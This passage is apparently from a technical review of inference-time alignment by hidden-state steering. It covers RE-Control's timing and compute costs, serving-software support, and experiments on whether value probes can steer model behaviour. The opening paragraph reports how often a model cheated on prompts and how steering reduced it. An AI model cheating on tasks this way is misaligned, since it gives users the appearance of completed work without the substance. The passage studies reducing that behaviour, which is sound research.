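The directions also transferred to 309 non-coding prompts, though less well. Without steering, the model cheated on 42% of them. The fixed shift reduced this to 28%, and an optimised shift with new target sentences reduced it to 6%, but the share of degenerate answers rose from 4% to 11%. The researchers needed 91 further prompts to choose new thresholds and strengths, because the activations were distributed differently from those in the coding tasks. A controller with a learned value function would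 probably need similar retuning for each new domain, and its value network might also need new training data.

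## Timing measurements and the cost of each edit

A hidden-state controller slows down every answer it steers, because it must finish its gradient steps before the model can sample the next token. In the runs that Kong and colleagues timed, the delay ranged from about 40% to nearly 200%, even though the value network is tiny next to the base model.

### Operations per token

The three-layer value network has about 33.6 million weights. A prediction takes one multiplication and one addition per weight. Backpropagation to the hidden state takes about as many again, because the weights stay fixed and need no gradients of their own. One update therefore costs

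$$2 \times 2 \times 33.6 \text{ million} \approx 0.13 \text{ billion operations}$$

A 7-billion-parameter base model needs about 14 billion operations per token by the same rule. Thirty updates take 4 billion operations, or 29% of the base model's total. The hundred updates in *Pref-CTRL* take 13.4 billion, nearly as many as the base model's forward pass. A two-layer value network halves the number of operations in each update.

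### Why the measured delay is longer

Kong and colleagues timed their test runs on A100 GPUs, generating 32 answers at a time. The table compares the extra time with the extra operations. Its last column gives the time for prefix-scored decoding, which reweights ten candidate tokens.

| Base model and dataset | Updates | Base model, hours | RE-Control, hours | Extra time | Extra operations | Prefix-scored decoding, hours |
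|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B, HH-RLHF | 30 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 42% | 29% | 32.13 |
| Falcon-7B, HH-RLHF | 200 | 0.67 | 1.93 | 188% | 96% | 48.13 |
| Vicuna-7B, SHP | 50 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 62% | 24% | 14.15 |
| Llama3-8B, SHP | 30 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 62% | 13% | 12.16 |

These timings are rough. For example, Falcon-7B took 0.56 hours with static steering, less than without steering, although adding a vector can't save time. Still, the extra time in every row is greater than the operation count would suggest.

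The updates are small and have to run one after another. Each needs the hidden state produced by the previous one, so the GPU can't run all thirty at once. Each update also requires several separate GPU instructions, and issuing them can take longer than executing them.

The SHP runs, which used 1,000 prompts, allow a rough check. Batches of 32 with up to 128 tokens per answer require about 4,100 rounds of generation. For Vicuna-7B, the extra 0.08 hours comes to 70 milliseconds per round, or 1.4 milliseconds per update. At an A100's rated speed, reading the value network's weights and doing the arithmetic for all 50 updates should take about 2 milliseconds. Nearly all the delay therefore seems to be software overhead, and better code could remove much of it. Some of that overhead may not depend on the number of updates, since Llama3-8B took as long with 30 updates as Vicuna-7B did with 50.

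*ReBRAC-v2* (2026) offers a similar comparison from robot control. Its controller can either pick the best of several candidate actions or refine an action along a value gradient. With the whole procedure compiled for the GPU, sampling alone took 1.114 milliseconds, choosing among 32 candidates took 1.207, and sampling with gradient refinement took 1.587. The gradient steps added about five times as much delay as the extra candidates, which the GPU could process in parallel.

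### Batching and the gap with controlled decoding

Larger batches help RE-Control because it runs one set of instructions for the whole batch. Kong and colleagues found that the time gap between RE-Control and the base model shrank as they increased the batch size from 1 to 8, 16 and 32. They call the gap negligible at 32, which understates the 42% gap in their own results.

Batching also accounts for much of RE-Control's speed advantage over controlled decoding. On HH-RLHF with Vicuna-7B, prefix-scored decoding took 32 hours and reward-guided decoding took 47, compared with 0.85 for RE-Control. But the controlled-decoding code could generate only one answer at a time, although the method itself allows batching. Running ten candidates through the base model takes about 140 billion operations per token, roughly eight times RE-Control's 18 billion, yet prefix-scored decoding took 38 times as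 long. The remaining factor of about five probably comes mostly from the lack of batching.

A fairer comparison runs both methods one answer at a time. Kong and colleagues varied the number of updates for RE-Control and the number of candidates for controlled decoding. When both took about 155 minutes, RE-Control had a win rate of 75% and controlled decoding had 62%. If both figures come from the usual 300 prompts, that gap is too large to be due to chance. The comparison still favours RE-Control somewhat, because controlled decoding kept its default weight on the reward.

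### Best-of-N and AISP

Best-of-N uses far more arithmetic than RE-Control, but it can generate its samples in parallel. With a 7-billion-parameter reward model, best-of-2 takes about 56 billion operations per token of the final answer, half for generating two answers and half for scoring them. RE-Control with 30 updates takes 18 billion and doesn't run the reward model. On a lightly used GPU, the second sample may still add less delay than RE-Control's gradient steps, but on a busy GPU it takes up capacity that could serve another user. Unlike best-of-N, RE-Control can also show each word as the model produces it.

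Kanai and colleagues timed best-of-32 at 7.68 seconds per prompt, using Llama3-8B, UltraRM and 128-token answers on one A100. One round of their method, AISP, which adjusts noise in the hidden state between rounds, took 7.75 seconds with the same number of samples. Updating the noise therefore adds only about 1% to the time.

The full method uses 32 rounds, which would take about four minutes per prompt at that speed. Best-of-1024 would take as long on the same GPU, but 32 GPUs could finish it in about eight seconds. AISP can't run its rounds in parallel, because each depends on the rewards from the one before, but it can process several prompts at once. With four prompts, eight samples per prompt and four rounds, AISP took 9.35 seconds per prompt, against 6.83 for best-of-32. Sorting the prompts by length cut AISP's time to 7.38 seconds, because short prompts no longer had to wait for long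 ones.

Best-of-N can also be made more efficient. *AdaBoN* (Raman, Asi and Kale, 2025) first draws a few answers to each prompt to estimate how widely the rewards vary, then allocates the remaining samples to the prompts where they are likely to help most. Across 12 pairings of language model and reward model, this was competitive with an even allocation that used 20% more samples.

### When fine-tuning becomes cheaper

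Fine-tuning requires extra compute only during training, because the model runs at its original speed once the developer merges the LoRA matrices into the weights. A controller also takes a fixed amount of compute to train, but it then adds computation to every answer.

The table estimates both for a 7-billion-parameter model, in units of $10^{18}$ operations. It assumes that a prompt and answer together average 300 tokens, with 128 in the answer. DPO uses 10,000 steps of 16 preference pairs each, as in Kong and colleagues' run. Training takes six operations per weight per token, counting the forward pass, the backward pass and a second forward pass through the frozen reference model. The controller's operation counts are based on the published settings, including 100 passes over the stored hidden states.

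| | HH-RLHF, 30 updates | SHP, 50 updates |
|---|---|---|
| Generating training answers | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| Scoring them | 0.7 | 2.7 |
| Training the value network | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Controller, total fixed cost | 1.8 | 4.6 |
| DPO, total fixed cost | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Answers before DPO is cheaper | 4.4 million | none |

On HH-RLHF, the controller uses less total compute than DPO until about 4.4 million answers, or 1.3 million with 100 updates per token. On SHP, it uses more from the start because it needs 349,000 generated answers and a 13-billion-parameter model to score them. These results are sensitive to the assumptions. If DPO needed twice as much training, the controller would use less compute until about 12 million answers on HH-RLHF and 8 million on SHP.

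Fine-tuning's advantage is larger when measured in GPU time instead of operations. At 40% of an A100's rated speed, the DPO run would take about nine hours. Kong and colleagues' SHP timings imply that steering adds 0.29 seconds of GPU time per answer, assuming one GPU, so the added time would reach nine hours after about 110,000 answers. At the speed they measured, generating the 349,000 training answers would already have taken 45 hours, though faster generation software would shorten that considerably.

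Storage adds to the fixed overhead, because the hidden states take up to about 170 gigabytes for HH-RLHF and 370 for SHP. An 80-gigabyte GPU can't hold that much, so the training software has to keep reloading them. Training on fewer answers would reduce all of this overhead, though it might make the value function less accurate.

A developer with several objectives can reuse the base model's answers and hidden states, because they don't change when the reward does. On HH-RLHF, a second controller would need only new scores and a new value network, which would take about 1.1 units instead of 1.8. A controller is therefore most economical for objectives that change often or that each serve few users.

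### What serving software has to support

RE-Control needs access to the vector that enters the output matrix. Anyone who hosts an open-weight model has that access, but a customer who only receives text from a provider doesn't, so the provider would have to run the controller.

The serving software may make editing hidden states difficult even for the model's host. Ko, Fang and colleagues (2026) explain in *vLLM Hook v1* that vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running language models, doesn't normally let users read or change hidden states. Their plug-in lets users do both, and it keeps vLLM's CUDA graphs, which are recorded sequences of GPU instructions that the software can launch together. With ordinary PyTorch hooks, the usual way for researchers to edit activations, vLLM has to issue the instructions one by one.

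*OrigaMI* (2026) reports that steering a single layer raised the average time between tokens by 154% with NNsight and 443% with TransformerLens, two research tools, and attributes this to the loss of CUDA graphs. *EasySteer* (Xu, Mei and colleagues, 2025) built static steering into vLLM and lost much less speed. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model and large batches, adding a vector at all 28 layers cut throughput by 12% for short answers and 6.5% for long ones. For a single short request, the loss was 21%. Two research libraries doing the same job on long answers in batches were 11 and 22 times slower than EasySteer.

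Those figures are for vectors chosen in advance. *VERS* (2026) also steers inside vLLM, using a hook that stores only a vector and a schedule for applying it. RE-Control, by contrast, would need to run its whole gradient loop inside the serving software. Reading the hidden state is easier than editing it, and *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (2026) describes a way to read it that adds little overhead and usually leaves the output identical.

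The loop looks suitable for a CUDA graph because it repeats the same few matrix multiplications a fixed number of times. Pre-Control, the variant that stops when the predicted score reaches a target, would be harder to record as a graph because its number of updates varies. In a batch, every answer would also have to wait for the slowest one.

Faster serving increases the controller's relative delay unless the controller also gets faster. In the Vicuna-7B run on SHP, each round took about 114 milliseconds without steering, and steering added about 70. If faster software cut the 114 milliseconds to 20 but steering still added 70, the delay would rise from about 60% to 350% of the unsteered time.

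One practical advantage of last-layer edits is that they don't alter the stored keys and values for a given text, so steered and unsteered requests can share a batch and reuse the same stored prompt.

### Guiding only the uncertain tokens

Leaving most tokens unsteered also saves time. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this for controlled decoding in *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering*. Their method computes the entropy of the next-token distribution, which is high when the probability is spread across several tokens. A value model reweights the ten most likely candidates when the entropy is above a threshold, and otherwise the base model continues unguided.

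Performance usually peaked when the method guided between 20% and 80% of tokens, and choosing tokens by entropy worked better than choosing them at random or by position. In one test with Qwen3-1.7B, GPT-4o rated answers to general requests 6.97 out of 10 with selective guidance and 6.89 with guidance at every token. For harmful requests, the ratings were 8.17 and 8.11.

In most settings, guiding about 20% of tokens matched best-of-8. Hu and colleagues put the compute at twice that of ordinary generation, compared with eight times for best-of-8. Their value model is as large as the base model and scores ten candidates at each guided token, so the guidance alone requires two passes per token on average. The base model's own pass brings the total to three, still far below eight.

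They also combined selective guidance with best-of-N and timed it on an H200 GPU. At matched quality, the combination cut sampling time from 58.5 to 10.7 seconds for Qwen3-1.7B and from 85.4 to 9.1 seconds for Qwen3-4B, but roughly doubled memory use. The test used a batch size of 1, so best-of-N may have generated its answers one after another. If so, running them in parallel would narrow the gap.

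Hu and colleagues suggest hidden-state steering as future work. It should suit selective guidance, which edits only some tokens, because a short last-layer edit achieves little when the model is already sure of its next token. Editing 20% of tokens would cut RE-Control's extra arithmetic with 30 updates from 29% to about 6%. Each edited token would need a second multiplication by the output matrix, because the software must compute the original probabilities before deciding whether to edit. For Vicuna-7B, this multiplication takes about as much arithmetic as two updates.

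Selective editing would save the most time when the model generates a single answer, because the controller could skip the loop at four tokens out of five. In a batch of 32 answers that reach uncertain tokens independently, the chance that at least one needs an edit at a given step is $1 - 0.8^{32}$, or 99.9%, so the loop would run at almost every step. This would save little time, since most of the measured delay is overhead that the whole batch shares.

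## Experiments on whether a readable value controls behaviour

A hidden-state controller assumes that a network can predict reward from the model's hidden state, and that moving the state in the direction that raises the prediction changes what the model does. Benchmarks of finished answers test both assumptions together, so a weak result could mean that either one failed. In 2026 several groups tested them separately by examining the model's internals.

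### Reading value from hidden states

There is good evidence that value is readable, at least for tasks with checkable answers. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (Choi, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) used linear regression to predict how often a model would solve a problem. The inputs were hidden states from the end of the prompt and the end of the reasoning in one attempt, plus the model's average uncertainty about its tokens. The training target came from other attempts at the same problem, so the regression could not succeed just by detecting whether that one attempt was correct.

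For Qwen3-4B on a set of mathematics problems, the regression's predictions had a correlation of 0.87 with the success rate over eight attempts. A separate value model as large as Qwen3-4B reached 0.68. The regression had the higher correlation in 18 of 20 pairings of model and dataset, which included some with a 120-billion-parameter model. The comparison somewhat favours the regression, because it was given a complete attempt while the value model was given only the prompt.

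Choi and colleagues also tried seven nonlinear networks on the same inputs, and all had lower correlations (0.75 to 0.81) than the linear version (0.83). They used the predictions to make reinforcement learning more stable and did not edit hidden states. They leave open whether the method works for rewards from a judge or a rubric, which are closer to the preference scores that RE-Control predicts.

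Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, trained a value network much like RE-Control's, then zeroed the 1% of hidden-state coordinates it relied on most. Doing this in a single early layer cut a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MATH500 from 75.2% to an average of 20.3% across the four layers they tried. Zeroing a random 1% left it at 74.6%. The value network therefore seems to read coordinates that the model needs, though the researchers caution that these may simply be coordinates with unusually large activations. It is also much easier to break a model by deleting information than to improve it by adjusting that information.

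### When the readout is right and the model is wrong

*Represented but Not Used* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of both assumptions. It studies Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and GPT-OSS-20B as agents on two tasks. In the first, the agent has 24 moves to reach a goal on a 5×5 grid. It sees only the four neighbouring cells, but the prompt lists every cell seen so far. In the second, WebShop, the agent searches a simulated shopping site, clicks on products and buys one. It earns a reward between 0 and 1 for how well the purchase matches the instruction.

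On the grid, the value of a move is minus the number of steps left to the goal after it, counting unseen cells as free. Suppose the agent is at [1,1], the goal is at [1,4] and the cell directly above the agent is blocked. Moving left or right leaves four steps, while moving down leaves six because the agent must then go around the blocked cell. If blocked cells are ignored, the distance is four in all three cases. Luo and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict the values of all four moves from the hidden state at the end of the prompt.

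The shopping task has no exact answer, so the researchers estimated the value of clicking on a product from 40 continuations sampled from the same model, which is the kind of quantity RE-Control's value function predicts. A linear classifier then predicted which of two products had the higher value by comparing the hidden states at their identifiers in the prompt.

The table shows how often this readout and the model's own choice identified the better action.

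| Task and model | Both right | Only readout right | Only model right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, Qwen2.5-7B | 39.6% | 58.3% | 1.8% | 0.3% |
| Grid, GPT-OSS-20B | 62.2% | 37.5% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Grid, Qwen2.5-32B | 64.0% | 34.2% | 0.2% | 1.6% |
| Shopping, Qwen2.5-7B | 40.4% | 43.9% | 8.3% | 7.4% |
| Shopping, GPT-OSS-20B | 42.5% | 39.8% | 12.7% | 5.0% |
| Shopping, Qwen2.5-32B | 40.4% | 39.8% | 9.5% | 10.3% |

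The readout was right in at least 98% of grid states and 80% of shopping states. The models chose the better product only 49% to 55% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing between two products. Some of the shopping errors may come from noise in the labels, since an average of 40 rewards can have a standard error of up to 0.08 and many products will differ by less than that.

Luo and colleagues conclude that the models represent value without reliably using it. The results can be read more cautiously, as showing only that the hidden states contain enough information to choose better. The researchers trained the readout on the correct values, while the models had no training on these tasks, so the readout's better performance is not surprising. The readout may also combine information that the models never combine themselves. It still ranked moves correctly when an obstacle made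 the straight-line distance misleading, which rules out that distance as a shortcut but doesn't show that the models compute the value.

The practical conclusion for a controller is the same either way. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) makes a similar argument about a gap between what models believe and how they act. Without assuming anything about how the model uses a decoded belief internally, we can compare the payoff available from that belief with the payoff the model gets.

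### Natural Value Transport

If a value is readable from a model's hidden states but the model acts against it, an edit to those states might make the model's behaviour match the value. Luo and colleagues compared two ways of choosing the direction of that edit.

One follows the probe. On the grid, it is the smallest change to the hidden state that alters the four predicted values by the requested amounts. The other, Natural Value Transport (NVT), starts from pairs of situations with different values and asks how the hidden state differs between them. It fits a matrix $B$ that predicts the difference in hidden states, $\Delta h$, from the difference in values, $\Delta v$:

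$$\min_B \sum_i w_i \lVert \Delta h_i - B\,\Delta v_i \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert B \rVert^2$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight of pair $i$, and $\lambda$ keeps the entries of $B$ small. To aim for a change of $\delta v$ in the value, the controller adds $B\,\delta v$ to the hidden state. Each grid pair consisted of two prompts that differed only in whether one cell was free or blocked, and $\Delta v$ was the resulting change in the readout's predictions. Each shopping pair consisted of two products on the same page.

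The probe predicts value from hidden states and NVT does the reverse, so they can give different edit directions. Suppose a hidden state has two coordinates, $h_1 = v + n$ and $h_2 = n$, where $v$ is the value and $n$ is unrelated noise. The best probe computes $h_1 - h_2$, which recovers $v$ exactly. The smallest edit that raises its prediction by 1 is (0.5, −0.5). But when $v$ itself rises by 1, the state moves by (1, 0), which is the edit NVT finds. If the later layers use only $h_1$, the probe's edit has half the effect of NVT's. If they use $h_1 - h_2$ instead, both edits have the same effect and the probe's is smaller. An experiment is needed to determine which case applies.

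Luo and colleagues measured the effect with a steering slope. They applied each edit at strengths $\alpha$ from 0 to 16 and recorded the log-probability of the action the readout favoured minus that of the alternative. The slope is the average rise in this difference per unit of $\alpha$. For example, if the slope is 0.1, an edit of strength 8 raises the difference by 0.8, which multiplies the odds of the favoured action by about 2.2.

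The probe's edit had little effect at any layer. This may be partly because the edit was small, particularly in the shopping task, where it was only the component of the NVT edit along the probe's direction. Scaling it to the same length as the NVT edit gave positive slopes at some layers, but those layers differed between tasks. NVT worked more consistently, mainly in later layers.

The NVT edit was compared with two control edits of the same length. One used a random direction. The other used a scrambled version of NVT, made either by pairing each value difference with the wrong hidden-state difference before fitting (on the grid) or by shuffling the coordinates of the fitted vector (in the shop). Neither control consistently reproduced NVT's pattern, so the edit's direction matters as well as its length. It is less clear whether that direction represents only value. Marking a cell as blocked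 changes everything the model represents about that cell, so the grid edit may work partly by imitating an obstacle.

### Other cases where reading and steering diverge

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, found the same split for simpler concepts. They tested a range of directions between a discriminant, which adjusts for variation within each class, and the difference between the two class averages. To compare them fairly, they scaled the edits so that each changed the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount.

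In all three models they tested, the direction that best detected truthfulness steered poorly, with only 21% to 64% of the effect of the difference in averages, which was much worse at detection. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the difference in averages, so how well the best detector steers depends on the concept. Their explanation also fits NVT's advantage over the probe, because NVT with a single value difference is a weighted average of hidden-state differences, but they did not test NVT.

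Probe accuracy may also be a poor guide to where to edit. In *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation*, Yan and Yao (2026) ranked 256 attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the components that move information between tokens. They ranked the heads first by how well a probe could tell safe code from vulnerable code, and then by how much disabling each head changed the model's preference for safe code. The two rankings were almost unrelated for all five kinds of vulnerability.

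The choice of heads also affected steering. On 51 prompts that risked a cross-site scripting flaw, the unedited model wrote vulnerable code 54.9% of the time. Steering the heads with the best probes reduced this only to 52.9%. Steering the most influential heads reduced it to 17.6%, but also cut the share of working code from 90.2% to 78.4%. Yao also worked on the study by Luo and colleagues, so the two results are not fully independent.

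Other groups report the same pattern. *Representation Without Control* (2026) found a signal in Gemma for whether a gain or loss had been realised, but steering along it did not reliably change the model's risk choices. A trained probe can still be useful for steering. In *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), which studied conflicting instructions, steering along the direction that best separated the cases worked poorly, but steering along the average of four separately trained probes controlled which instruction the model followed.

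### A controller with a readout and a transport map

Luo and colleagues then combined the readout with NVT. At each decision, the readout acts as a sensor and identifies the action with the highest predicted value. NVT acts as an actuator and edits the hidden state to favour that action, but the model still makes the choice. The sensor and actuator can use different layers, such as layers 19 and 21 in Qwen2.5-7B on the grid.

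The table shows results before and after steering. The outcome is the success rate on the grid and the average reward in the shop. A loop means the agent alternated between the same two actions.

| Task and model | Episodes | Outcome | Episodes with a loop | Decisions changed | Invalid actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, Qwen2.5-7B | 100 | 0.14 → 0.30 | 85% → 64% | 24.2% | 0% → 0.17% |
| Grid, GPT-OSS-20B | 100 | 0.58 → 0.64 | 43% → 38% | 16.9% | 0% → 0% |
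| Grid, Qwen2.5-32B | 100 | 0.59 → 0.68 | 41% → 32% | 37.3% | 0% → 0% |
| Shopping, Qwen2.5-7B | 671 | 0.473 → 0.501 | 7.2% → 6.1% | 42.3% | 0% → 1.0% |
| Shopping, GPT-OSS-20B | 503 | 0.417 → 0.458 | 15.5% → 14.9% | 16.5% | 0.1% → 0.4% |
| Shopping, Qwen2.5-32B | 454 | 0.358 → 0.452 | 2.0% → 1.8% | 55.1% | 9.7% → 6.2% |

All six outcomes improved. The paper gives no error bars, but by a rough calculation the gains for Qwen2.5-7B on the grid and Qwen2.5-32B in the shop are each about 2.8 standard errors, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. The other four gains are each less than 1.5 standard errors. A test that pairs the runs on each map or shopping task might detect smaller effects.

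The invalid-action rates suggest steering did not badly damage the agents' output, but the grid figures count only answers the software could not parse. When an agent proposed a move off the grid or into a known obstacle, the software replaced it with the highest-scored valid move. The paper doesn't make clear whether the unsteered runs also had this correction. If they didn't, it could account for some of the improvement.

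Luo and colleagues also ran the closed-loop experiment without controls, testing only NVT and not probe-direction or random edits. A random edit would have been an especially useful comparison on the grid, because an agent that keeps moving back and forth between two cells might benefit from almost any disturbance.

The readout identified the best move in about 98% of states for Qwen2.5-7B, yet steering raised success only to 30%. Software that executed the readout's preferred move would probably have done better, and would avoid most of the remaining errors if the readout stayed that accurate. Luo and colleagues deliberately left this out because they wanted to study how value influences the model's own choices. For someone who only wants a better agent with four possible moves, scoring the moves directly, as in controlled decoding, makes more sense than editing hidden states.

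The method also needs new data for each task. Training the grid readout took 1,200 maps, and the shopping version needed 40 continuations for every candidate product. The shopping version covers clicks on products but not searches, because the agent writes its own search terms instead of choosing from a fixed list. Both the readout and the transport map are linear, so the experiments don't show whether a nonlinear controller would close more of the gap.

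### What carries over to RE-Control

These results don't show that RE-Control's edits are weak, because Luo and colleagues edited intermediate layers, where later layers can amplify or cancel an edit. RE-Control edits the last layer, so no later layer can cancel its edits, but these edits can still make the wrong tokens more likely if the value network's gradient is misleading.

RE-Control finds its direction more like the probe does than like NVT does. If its value network were linear, the gradient would be the same weight vector at every token, and every edit would follow the probe's direction. A ReLU network's gradient changes with the hidden state, but the network is still trained for prediction rather than control. Kong and colleagues implemented static steering as the linear case, and it had a lower win rate than RE-Control in all four of their settings. A gradient that adapts to each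 token therefore seems to help, though they did not test a transport map.

RE-Control also acts through the text, which may be an advantage. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B on a larger grid with a locked door. A nonlinear readout of the model's activations predicted how firmly it had settled on a move. But adding a direction associated with a particular move to the same activations produced that move in only 3.6% of cases, the same rate as a random direction. Writing a sentence into the model's reasoning that recommended its second choice switched the preferred move in every case where the model gave its eventual move a probability below 70%, and in 62.5% of cases where that probability was at least 95%. RE-Control, however, has to change the text one token at a time rather than insert a whole sentence.

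Human preference may also be harder to read from hidden states than distance to a goal or success on a mathematics problem. The earlier failure to train a value function on HH-RLHF with one reward model suggests that preference isn't always readable.

None of these groups tested RE-Control's own value network, but a similar experiment would be straightforward. Researchers could sample token positions, take the ten most likely next tokens at each position, have the base model write 40 continuations from each token, and score them with the reward model. They could then check whether RE-Control's edit moves probability towards the tokens with the highest average reward, and compare it with a random edit and a transport map that have the same KL divergence. A hundred positions would take 40,000 short continuations, about a ninth of the number of answers used to train the value function on SHP.
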